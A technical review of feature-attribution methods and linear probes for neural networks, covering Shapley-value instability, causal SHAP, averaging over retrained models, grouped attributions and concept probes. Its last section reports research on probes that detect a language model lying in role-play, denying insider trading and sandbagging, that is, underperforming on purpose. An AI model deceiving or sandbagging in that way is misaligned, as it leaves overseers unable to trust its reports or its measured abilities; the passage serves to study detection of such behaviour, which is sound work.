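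More data would not always help, because different causal graphs can produce identical data. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₃, and x₃ affects the target. If every step adds noise with a variance of one, the Shapley shares of the explained variance are 11% for x₁, 28% for x₂ and 61% for x₃, although x₁ and x₂ add no information about the target once x₃ is known. A reversed chain, from the target to x₃ to x₂ to x₁, can produce the same normal distribution. The Shapley shares would be the same, but changing x₁ would affect the target only in the first chain.

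In calibration, the target affects the readings. Causal SHAP gives a score of zero to any input that has no causal path to the target, so with the correct causal graph for a wheat spectrum, it would give every wavelength a score of zero.

The improvements on real data were tiny. Ng and colleagues added inputs to a model in order of their scores and measured how well the model separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

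| Data | Causal SHAP | Best alternative | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irritable bowel syndrome | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.0005 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 | 0.0008 |

The standard deviations over five runs (the figures after the ± signs) are roughly 20 to 50 times larger than the differences, so these results give no reason to prefer Causal SHAP to the best alternative. Inputs that predict well also score well on this test whether or not they are causes, so even a clearly better score would not have shown that the method found causal inputs.

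Martin and Haufe argue that causal structure can't in general be recovered from observations alone, and ask the analyst to supply the causal graph. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose. With their numbers, a glucose reading of 130 means a 21% probability of diabetes after an average breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 0.5% after one with 85 grams. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

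The cc-Shapley method treats the other inputs, here glucose, as if someone had set them by hand instead of observing them. Neither breakfast nor diabetes caused a glucose level that was set by hand, so knowing about breakfast no longer helps predict diabetes, and breakfast scores zero. The suppressor in x₁ − x₂ scores zero for the same reason. With this change, the scores no longer add up to the prediction.

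Even with a correct graph, cc-Shapley doesn't isolate causes, because it conditions on the observed value of the input it is scoring instead of setting that value. In the milk study, a reading that responds only to the other fats would still get credit, because it is associated with the fatty acid of interest.

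## Do attributions survive retraining, and do averaging or grouping help?

The methods in the previous section score the inputs of one trained model. Companies and laboratories retrain their models, and when inputs are redundant, the scores of those inputs can change a lot even if the new model predicts as well as the old one. An analyst can average the scores over many retrained models or score correlated inputs as a group. Both approaches make the scores more stable but also change what the scores describe.

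### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can have three properties that users might expect of it. They start from a global score for each input, such as the average size of its Shapley values over many cases. A ranking is

- faithful to a model if it places input j above input k whenever j has the higher score in that model;
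- stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure can produce;
- complete if it places one input above the other in every pair.

(In other work on Shapley values, "complete" means that the scores add up to the model's output.)

The proof assumes that training can produce one model in which feature j has the higher score and another in which feature k does. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, j ranks above k for both models. But faithfulness to the second model requires k to rank above j, which is a contradiction.

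Faithfulness to the first model requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to the second requires ranking k above j, so no single ranking can satisfy both, whether or not completeness is also required. Caraker's remedy relies on ties, which under these definitions avoid contradicting either model but are faithful to neither.

The theorem therefore matters only if retrained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that they will if training involves randomness and the two inputs are interchangeable, because each input then ranks higher half the time. In a standard breast cancer data set, two measures of tumour cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Correlation alone does not make the order unstable, though. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the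 time, and in data on 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable order.

A fitting procedure without randomness, such as least squares, always returns the same model from the same data, so its ranking never changes. In the earlier case with a correlation of 0.99, refitting the same 100 samples gives the weights 1.2 and −0.2 every time, although another 100 samples could easily reverse them. A ranking can therefore stay the same over any number of retraining runs on the same data and still be due to chance in which samples were drawn.

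### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets. For each, they trained 20 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seeds. XGBoost is a program for gradient-boosted trees, which adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. They counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, the less common order of the two inputs appeared in more than 10% of the models.

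By this measure, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% of those with 20 or more.

The paper's introduction describes the 68% figure as the share of data sets in which the most important input changes, but the survey counted any correlated pair, including two inputs that hardly matter. Large data sets are also more likely to be counted because they have more pairs. If a pair's less common order has a true probability of 5%, the pair has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck. With 50 such pairs, at least one would exceed it 98% of the time if the pairs were independent. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models misses many borderline pairs, but they don't account for these false alarms.

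Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees. On the breast cancer data, 380 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable across 20 small networks, compared with 162 across 50 boosted-tree models. Shapley values for networks are approximations, so some of this instability could be sampling error. But repeating the approximation 20 times on one fixed network produced only 47 unstable pairs, so most of the disagreement came from retraining.

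The evidence on language models is more limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to classify reviews as positive or negative, and scored each word by its attention weight. The ranking of neighbouring words was unstable in 14.5% of pairs. With five models, a pair counts as unstable if just one model ranks it differently from the others. The scores were also attention weights rather than Shapley values.

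### Boosted trees, lasso and random forests

The way a model learns affects how unevenly it divides credit between interchangeable inputs. Caraker and colleagues derive the ratio between the highest score in a group of correlated inputs and the other scores in terms of their correlation, ρ.

| Model | Predicted ratio | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 1/(1 − ρ²) | The first input chosen takes all the signal it shares with the others |
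| Lasso | Infinite | The model keeps exactly one input from each group |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as the number of trees grows | Each tree is equally likely to choose any input in the group |

In boosted trees, the first tree has to split on one of the two correlated inputs. Later trees fit only what remains, and the first input leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the other's variance unpredicted. The formula also assumes that an input's score is proportional to how often the trees split on it, which is only roughly true.

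At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3. In simulations, the ratio of splits was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. A single split captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed input. Replacing ρ² with (2/π)ρ² in the formula to account for this lowers the predicted ratio to 2.1, which fits the single-split trees but not the deeper ones.

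The bound for the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, is too broad, because the lasso doesn't always reduce a correlated group to one input. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and true weights of 0.5 each. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.1 (added to half the mean squared error), the lasso gives each a weight of 0.43, so the ratio is 1. At a correlation of 0.99, with 100 samples and a noise variance of one, the lasso drops one of the two inputs in about half of data sets.

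A random forest trains each tree separately on a random resample of the data and averages their predictions. If each of 100 trees splits once on one of two interchangeable inputs, each input gets about 50 splits, give or take 5. With 10,000 trees, each gets about 5,000, give or take 50, so the scores become almost equal, but either input is still equally likely to rank first. Because all the resamples come from the same original sample, adding trees can't correct for a sample that happens to favour one input. Caraker and colleagues did not test the bounds for the lasso and random forests experimentally.

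They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy those assumptions.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The analyst trains 25 or more models with different random seeds, calculates each input's average absolute Shapley value in each model, and averages these scores over the models. For each pair of inputs, the analyst divides the average difference in score by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the two inputs count as tied.

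The number of models needed depends on the pair. Let Δ be the average difference between the two scores, and σ its standard deviation from one model to the next. To put the right input first 95% of the time takes about

2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. For the two cell-size measures with a correlation of 0.98, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the analyst needs about 120. The experiment agrees with this slow convergence. The flip rate was 45% for single models, 44% for averages of five and still 30% for averages of 25. It was zero for averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every such average contained the same ones. By the formula's own logic, a fresh set of 50 would put the wrong measure first about 14% of the time.

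When two inputs are interchangeable, averaging shrinks the difference between their scores, but either one is still equally likely to score higher. Only the rule for ties removes this arbitrary order. However, two inputs may tie only because the analyst hasn't trained enough models. The two cell-size measures, for example, would typically count as tied with 25 models but get separate ranks with more than about 170.

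Averaging absolute values can also inflate the scores. In the earlier two-input example, the two models have weights (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2), and each pair sums to 1. Averaging the weights gives (0.5, 0.5), which also sums to 1, but averaging their absolute values gives (0.7, 0.7), which sums to 1.4.

Averaging also doesn't help with suppressors, because it removes the variation caused by random seeds but not errors that all the models share. A calibration model that subtracts an interferent will do so after every retraining, so the suppressor's average score is high and steady.

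Conditional Shapley values, which preserve the correlations between inputs, don't always avoid the problem. Caraker and colleagues prove that they fail if two inputs have equal effects and the same position in the causal graph, and some model gives them different scores. Exact copies always get equal conditional values, so their order can't reverse. The order of near-copies can reverse, but their scores are almost the same.

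### The model in use

Attributions averaged over retrained models describe the training procedure. They are useful to a scientist who wants to know which inputs models of this kind generally use, but someone affected by a decision needs to know about the model that made it.

In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 25 credit models assessed 10,000 loan applications using five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, and three other inputs. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. The averaged scores gave every applicant a stable reason, but in 12% of cases that reason was a tie between kinds of income.

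An explanation that is stable across retraining can still be wrong about the model that made the decision. If the bank's model relies on salary and ignores bonuses, an applicant told that both counted might negotiate a larger bonus and be rejected again. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. For debugging a model in use, they recommend reporting that model's own scores, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. The same approach makes sense for explaining a decision to an applicant.

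They also say that using Shapley values to check a model for discrimination amounts to a coin toss when the inputs are collinear. This is true across retrained models, but two auditors who compute exact Shapley values for the same stored model in the same way will get the same scores. If a postcode falls from third to eighth place after retraining, the new model may really depend on it less. In that case, chance determines which model the bank uses, but the auditor can still correctly measure how much that model depends on postcode.

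A regulator who approves a whole training procedure does need to retrain the model, and should look at both the average and the spread of the scores. A moderate average for the postcode could mean that every model uses it a little, or that half rely on it heavily and the rest ignore it.

### Experiments that leave inputs correlated

Caraker and colleagues also ask how many samples are needed to tell which of two correlated inputs has the larger effect. Suppose a dairy scientist wants to know which of two fatty acids softens butter more, and changes the cows' feed to raise the first. If the second rises too, the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects.

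Let the acids have effects β + δ and β − δ, but suppose the scientist doesn't know which acid has which effect. Raising the first acid by one unit also raises the second by ρ, the correlation that remains after the intervention. The butter's softness therefore changes by

β + δ + ρ(β − δ) or β − δ + ρ(β + δ)

depending on which acid is stronger. These differ by only 2δ(1 − ρ). The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with one over its square, so it is proportional to

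σ²/[4δ²(1 − ρ)²]

where σ² is the noise variance. If the true effects are 1 and 0 and the noise variance is one, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of success needs about 6 samples when the remaining correlation is zero, 620 when it is 0.9 and 62,000 when it is 0.99.

The bound applies when the scientist compares softness only with the first acid. A scientist who also measures the second acid and fits a regression on both needs far fewer samples. The number needed then grows as 1/(1 − ρ), and about 310 samples are enough at a correlation of 0.99.

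The bound doesn't apply when an analyst edits a model's inputs, because the analyst can change one number and leave the other alone, which removes the correlation. This shows how the model responds, possibly to a combination that never occurs in nature, but not what softens butter. Stirring the pure acid into finished butter, instead of changing the feed, also removes the correlation, and that experiment does answer the question about butter.

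### Scoring a group as one input

Grouping avoids the unstable division of credit by giving the whole group one score. In the previous section, two exact copies got very different marginal Shapley values depending on whether the model was x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 or 10x₁ − 9x₂. If the analyst treats the copies as one input and always changes them together, the group's score is x for all three models, and the model is never tested on inputs where the copies disagree. However, the analyst can't tell from this score which of the three models they have.

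For spectra, the simplest groups are runs of neighbouring wavelengths. *SHAPCA* (Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, published by Contreras and colleagues in 2024, that divides the spectrum into zones and calculates a Shapley value or LIME score for each zone. It works on an existing neural network without retraining. But a substance such as fat can absorb in several distant zones, which the method treats as separate inputs, so it can still test the network on spectra with one fat band removed and the others intact, which no real sample would produce.

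SHAPCA itself groups wavelengths by how they vary together, wherever they are in the spectrum:

1. Reduce each spectrum to ten scores with sparse principal component analysis, a version of the usual method that sets many of a component's loadings (its weights on the wavelengths) to zero.
2. Train a classifier on these ten scores.
3. Calculate a Shapley value for each component.
4. Multiply each component's Shapley value by the absolute size of its loading at each wavelength, and add up the results. For a single spectrum, do this separately for positive and negative values.

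The last step turns ten scores into a curve over the whole spectrum. Zhang and colleagues draw it on top of the measured spectrum, with stronger shading where the contribution is larger, and use colour to show whether the signal is higher or lower than in other samples.

They tested the method on two data sets. One contains Raman spectra of cheek tissue from 77 patients, and the classifier had to distinguish healthy tissue from potentially malignant lesions. The other contains 5,215 reflectance spectra of five animal tissues and bone cement, which a surgeon might need to tell apart during an operation. For each method, they trained five models on overlapping parts of the data and compared the explanations on the same test spectra using cosine similarity, which is 1 for curves of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average similarity for individual spectra and the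 classifiers' accuracy over 100 separate runs.

| Data and classifier | Similarity, SHAPCA | Similarity, single wavelengths | Accuracy, SHAPCA | Accuracy, full spectrum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheek tissue, random forest | 0.62 | 0.57 | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Cheek tissue, support vector classifier | 0.24 | −0.07 | 68.1% | 75.7% |
| Surgical materials, random forest | 0.98 | 0.69 | 93.6% | 94.5% |
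| Surgical materials, support vector classifier | 0.46 | 0.37 | 97.2% | 99.3% |

SHAPCA was more consistent in every comparison in the table, but the gain for cheek tissue with a random forest was small. The largest improvement was for bone cement with a random forest, where the similarity of the average explanation rose from 0.33 to 0.97. Cement differs so much from tissue that a classifier can tell them apart at many wavelengths, and each retrained forest used different ones.

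Unlike zones, the method explains a new classifier trained on ten components, so an auditor can't use it to explain an existing network that reads the full spectrum. The new classifier was also less accurate in all four cases.

Some of the added stability is also automatic, because two neighbouring wavelengths with the same loadings get the same score in every run, whether the tissues differ at both wavelengths or only at one.

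Absolute loadings also make contributions add up when they should cancel. In the earlier calibration model x₁ − x₂, x₂ is a suppressor. For a sample whose readings are 2 and 0 relative to their averages, the two ordinary principal components contribute 0.55 and 1.45 to the prediction. Their absolute loadings are 0.85 and 0.53 on x₁, and 0.53 and 0.85 on x₂. The last step of SHAPCA therefore gives x₁ a score of 1.23 and the suppressor 1.52, even though the suppressor's reading is average.

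Some of the highlighted wavelengths do have a plausible chemical explanation. Bone marrow, for example, had high scores near 1200 and 1700 nanometres, where fat absorbs. Bone cement had a high score near 400 nanometres, where haemoglobin absorbs, even though cement contains no haemoglobin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses this absence to identify cement.

### Networks with known answers

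In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tested how correlation affects explanations of neural networks. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using correlations from real data. The target was a sum of functions, one per cell, so they knew how much each cell contributed.

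They then strengthened the correlations in steps, making nine versions of the data, and used four training set sizes, from 1,000 to 1 million maps. For each combination they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all. They scored the cells in two ways, with Shapley values and by multiplying each cell's value by the slope of the output with respect to that cell, and compared the scores with the true contributions.

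Stronger correlations did not make the scores less accurate on average. With 1,000 maps, average accuracy rose at first, probably because smoother maps made the task easier. But the results varied much more, and some explanations were worse than any at weaker correlations. With 1 million maps, the networks came close to the true function and the scores were accurate at every level of correlation.

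The variation could come from the scoring methods or from the networks. Krell and colleagues checked the methods by replacing cells with other values and measuring whether the output changed as much as the scores implied. The scores passed this check about equally well at all levels of correlation. This suggests that the scores described each network reasonably well and that the networks had learned different functions.

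The more closely the ten networks' explanations agreed, the closer they tended to be to the truth. An analyst who doesn't know the right answer could therefore treat disagreement as a warning that the explanations may be wrong. Agreement is less reassuring outside this test, because in the test every cause was among the inputs and nothing led the networks to rely on the same wrong input.

Grouping cells into two-by-two blocks brought the scores much closer to the truth. Adding up single-cell scores worked as well as scoring each block as a unit, so the networks had mostly differed in which of several neighbouring cells they used. Adding up scores may not work as well for other networks, because the target in this test was a simple sum. For example, if a network returns the larger of two identical inputs, both equal to 1, setting either one to zero changes nothing, so the separate effects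 add up to 0. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 1.

Inputs to forecasting models are also highly correlated, because a series usually changes little from one time step to the next. *Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting*, a draft working paper by Pizarroso Gonzalo, tests a random forest and two kinds of neural network on artificial series with known drivers. The inputs are lags, the values of each series at earlier times. Rankings of single lags were unstable after small refits. Scoring blocks of lags instead raised the rank correlation between refits by up to 0.23 for the tree models. Some of this gain may occur only because a few blocks are easier to rank consistently than many similar lags.

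The benchmark also shows why removing one input at a time is misleading. Removing a few of the highest-ranked lags hardly affected accuracy because other lags carried the same information, but removing the whole block for a true driver greatly reduced it. Pizarroso Gonzalo concludes that such scores mainly show what a model relies on, not what causes the process. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly warns that a model reduced to inputs selected by attribution can stay accurate without reflecting the right mechanism, particularly if the discarded inputs are correlated with those it keeps.

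### Who belongs in the group?

An earlier study led by Krell, *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, examined FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog from three-dimensional weather data. The explanations depended strongly on how the researchers grouped the inputs, and groupings at different scales could give opposite descriptions of the network. Krell and colleagues recommend comparing several groupings. Where they disagree, the network may be using a pattern larger than the smaller groups, so changing one small group at a time hardly affects the prediction.

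Even without such patterns, the grouping affects how credit is divided. Suppose three detectors always give the same reading. With conditional Shapley values, each gets a third of the credit. If the analyst groups the first two, the group counts as one player and gets half. The third detector gets the other half, up from a third, although neither the model nor the data has changed.

Grouping by correlation doesn't always produce natural boundaries either. In a wheat spectrum, almost every wavelength is almost perfectly correlated with the next. A rule that joins any two wavelengths with a correlation above 0.9 could therefore link the whole spectrum into one group, including wavelengths at opposite ends that are only weakly correlated. Fixed zones avoid this, but their edges are arbitrary, and an absorption band that crosses an edge has its credit split between two zones.

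A group with a high, steady score may not contain a cause. In the milk study, the wavelengths that follow total fat would form a natural group, and that group could receive most of the attribution every time a model for one fatty acid was retrained. The score wouldn't show whether any of those wavelengths respond to the acid itself, or which ones do.

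## Do linear probes find the directions a network uses?

A linear probe is a calibration model that takes the activations of a neural network layer as input instead of a spectrum. Researchers use it to predict a concept, such as whether a photograph shows a horse, but they also often treat its weights as the direction in which the network represents that concept. They may push the activations along this direction to change the network's behaviour, or use the direction to measure how much the output depends on the concept. A chemist would make the same assumption by treating the regression vector for protein as the spectrum of protein.

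### A layer as a spectrum

Linear probes raise much the same statistical issues as chemometrics. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer has 8,192 activations per word fragment, but in their data these varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Many different sets of probe weights can therefore give nearly the same predictions.

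This makes probes hard to compare. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their weights. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, the weights (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of −0.32, although they predict almost the same values. Ying and colleagues take the covariance matrix Σ of the activations into account:

w_A′Σw_B / √(w_A′Σw_A × w_B′Σw_B)

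This is the correlation between the outputs of probes A and B, which is 0.98 in the example. Across pairs of data sets, this correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one set worked on the other, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is partly a mathematical necessity, because a probe that agrees with an accurate probe must be fairly accurate itself. An analyst also needs labelled examples of the new data to calculate the correlation.

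Probes often have even fewer samples per input than calibration models. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used 100 images per concept to train probes on ResNet50, an image classifier. The probes separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. When separation is perfect, logistic regression without a penalty on the weights has no best solution. The weights keep growing, and their final direction depends on the fitting algorithm.

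Unlike spectra, activations affect the network's output, so an auditor can ask both how a concept changes the activations and how the activations change the output. A probe's weights show only one way to read the concept from the layer and do not necessarily describe either effect. Also, no equivalent of the Beer–Lambert law guarantees that concepts combine additively in a layer, so a linear probe can miss a concept that the network represents non-linearly.

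### Filters and patterns inside a network

The suppressor example also applies to probes. If one activation is the sum of a concept and an unrelated distractor, and another is the distractor alone, the probe's filter is again (1, −1) and the pattern is again (1, 0).

Suppose the rest of the network ignores the first activation and passes on the second. Then adding the concept doesn't change the output, and neither does a step along the pattern. A step along the filter lowers the output by 1, so an auditor who used the filter would wrongly conclude that the network responds to the concept.

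Suppose later layers subtract the second activation from the first. Their weights are then (1, −1), the same as the probe's. "The direction a network uses" can therefore mean either the direction in which a concept changes the activations or the direction along which later layers read it. A pattern estimates the first, while a filter matches the second only if the network happens to solve the same problem as the probe.

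Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply this distinction to concept activation vectors, which are supposed to point from activations without a concept to activations with it. Most researchers use a classifier's weights as the vector. Pahde and colleagues instead use a pattern, which is the covariance of each activation with the concept label, divided by the label's variance. If the label is 1 or 0 and a share p of the examples has the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the activation's two class means, and the variance is p(1 − p). The pattern is therefore the difference between the class means, and calculating it requires no classifier.

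In their toy experiment, the concept adds 1 to the first of two activations and nothing to the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). Both activations contain independent noise with variance σ², and a further disturbance moves them along a slanted line. If the disturbance has a variance of one and moves both activations equally, the best ratio of the second weight to the first is

−0.5/(σ² + 0.5)

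With σ² = 0.05, the ratio is −0.91, so the filter points 42 degrees away from the concept. The difference between class means stays at (1, 0), apart from sampling error. But with equally large classes and normally distributed noise, the filter classifies 95% of cases correctly, compared with 75% for the pattern.

The filter's direction also depends on the activations' units. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied the first activation by 1,000, the concept's effect on it became 1,000 times larger, but the classifier needed a weight only a thousandth as large. The filter therefore rotated away from the axis of the activation that carried the concept.

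They also tested three image networks using images in which they controlled the concept. For example, they printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer data set. They could then measure the concept's true direction by comparing an image's activations with and without it, much as a chemist records a pure spectrum. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three data sets, the pattern was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were, but the classifier separated the images better. The test favours the pattern because, if the two groups of images otherwise match, the difference between their mean activations estimates the change that the concept causes.

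Removing a shortcut is a more practical test. Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's direction. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the attribution fell from 62% to 26% when the pattern was used as the direction, but only to 54–60% when various classifiers were used. The share hardly changed in the other two networks with either method. In one of these, ResNet18, using the pattern raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, more than using any classifier did, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. The penalty may have removed useful information along with the timestamp.

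### What a probe's accuracy proves

An accurate probe may have learned something other than the concept. A probe for parts of speech, for instance, can score well by memorising which words are usually nouns. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

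Control tasks have the same limitation as shuffling the target in chemistry. They measure how well a probe could do by memorising, but a probe that detects a correlated concept instead of the intended one still passes easily. They also don't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, still use control tasks but also measure how much a language model uses the probe's directions. They calculate the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to its activations, and find what share of the squared gradient lies along those directions. They compare this share on a logarithmic scale with the share random directions would capture, then subtract the same quantity for a control probe to get the "Concept Energy".

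During the training of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the selectivity of probes for 12 linguistic concepts usually rose and stayed high, but Concept Energy often peaked early and then fell. A concept can therefore remain easy for a probe to detect while the model's prediction error becomes less sensitive to the probe's directions.

However, Concept Energy defines those directions by the probe's weights, which are a filter. In the example where the network passes on only the distractor, half of the squared slope lies along the filter and none along the pattern. In a layer with 1,000 activations, a random direction would capture 0.1% of the squared slope on average, so the concept would appear to matter 500 times more than a random direction. A more direct test is to remove the directions and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

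### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built deliberately misaligned probes to show how little accuracy proves. For each concept, they

1. trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without;
2. ran it on further images without the concept and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted;
3. trained a new probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the concept.

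The researchers trained the new probe for "horse" without any examples of horses. Such probes were still right 74% of the time on average when tested on the real concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that are correlated with a concept but not necessary for it, such as grass for horses. Their experiment shows that high accuracy isn't enough to validate a probe, but it doesn't show how much of the 81% comes from such features. The ordinary probe chose the false positives, so the new probe partly learned to copy that probe. If the false positives for "horse" include cows, the new probe may also have learned about legs, manes or tails,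 which are parts of a horse.

A more direct test is to replace the background of each test image with a random one. The table compares the usual classifier, the difference between class means, and a probe trained to mark where the object is in the image.

| Probe | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference between class means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
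| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |

With random backgrounds, the first two probes did little better than guessing. Some of the drop may come from the artificial look of the edited images, but the probe trained on outlines lost only about four points on the same images.

The difference between class means did worst here, although it came closest to the true direction in the work by Pahde and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a pattern includes any distractor correlated with the target. If most horses stand on grass, the difference between the means includes grass. More photographs of the same kind don't help, because if 99 of 100 horses are on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average. A classifier, however, can adjust its weights to fit that photograph. In the experiments, classifiers improved with more training images and the difference between means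 did not.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports the same problem in photographs of faces. High cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth often occur together, and their concept vectors are very similar. The paper adds a penalty that pushes the vectors towards right angles. If the penalty is too strong, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer represent the concepts. Even a moderate penalty assumes that the true directions are perpendicular, which correlated data can't confirm.

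### How much correlation can a probe tolerate?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by controlling the correlation between concepts. They used a grammar to generate sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data from 0 to 1, in steps, by adding sentences that combined the two. The test sentences had no such correlation.

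They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models' weights. Any difference between the results at low and high correlation therefore comes from the method that reads the activations, not from the network.

Mueller and colleagues compared probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained, without concept labels, to re-express activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then to reconstruct the activations from them. For each concept, they found the feature that correlated most strongly with the label and scored the autoencoder by that correlation on the test sentences. They scored each probe by the correlation between its output and the label.

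Probes recovered the concepts clearly better than the autoencoders up to a training correlation of 0.9. The probes' scores were steady up to 0.5 and fell beyond that, because fewer sentences contained one concept without the other. If two concepts each occur in half of the sentences, 25% of sentences still contain only one of them at a correlation of 0.5, but only 5% do at 0.9. At 1 there are no such sentences, so a probe can't learn to tell the concepts apart.

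One type of autoencoder kept a steady score even at a correlation of 1. It learns from the differences between pairs of sentences and assumes that only a few concepts change in each pair. Data alone can't separate two perfectly correlated concepts, so this result depends on the method's assumptions.

Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over about ten features. This suggests that changing a feature should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the best feature for each concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data and ran the rest of the model. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how the odds of every concept had changed. They ran this steering test only on autoencoder features, not on the directions found by probes.

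Steering raised the intended concept but also changed many unrelated ones. Selectivity here is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the absolute effects on the others, which differs from the selectivity of a control task. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. At a score of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so the average side effect is a little under half the size of the intended one.

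These side effects were already common when the correlation in the training data was 0.1, so that correlation doesn't explain them. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 (0.67) than at 0.1 (0.45). Each feature affected several concepts by itself, and steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects either.

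Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may push the network into states that never occur, so the feature could affect fewer concepts at normal values. The probes on the last layer may also confuse one concept with another. Still, the experiment shows that a feature whose values appear specific to one concept can affect several when an analyst changes it.

### Deception probes on new data

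A probe for deception has to work on lies that differ from those in its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. They then tested it on three other situations. In the first, the model played a trader who had used insider information and had to report this. In the second, the trader later had to confirm or deny it. In the third, which researchers call sandbagging, the model was told to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

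The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The role-play probe scored 0.87 on the trader's later denials, 0.71 on the trader's reports and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new situations scored between 0.87 and 0.95, using only the 100 largest principal components of the role-play activations. Those components therefore contained the information needed to separate deceptive from honest responses, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong weights for them.

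Yoo and Skapars then searched for components that would transfer. They added one at a time, choosing the component that most improved the score in the new situation but refitting the weights on the role-play data each time. With 8 to 15 components, the score rose to 0.93 for the trader's reports and 0.83 for sandbagging. They tested each selection on examples that the search had not used, as in double cross-validation, so luck in the search doesn't inflate these figures.

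Most of the components that transferred were not the ones the original probe relied on. The search chose only two of the 15 components with the largest weights in the role-play probe for any of the new situations. Choosing the components with the most variance also did much worse in the two harder situations.

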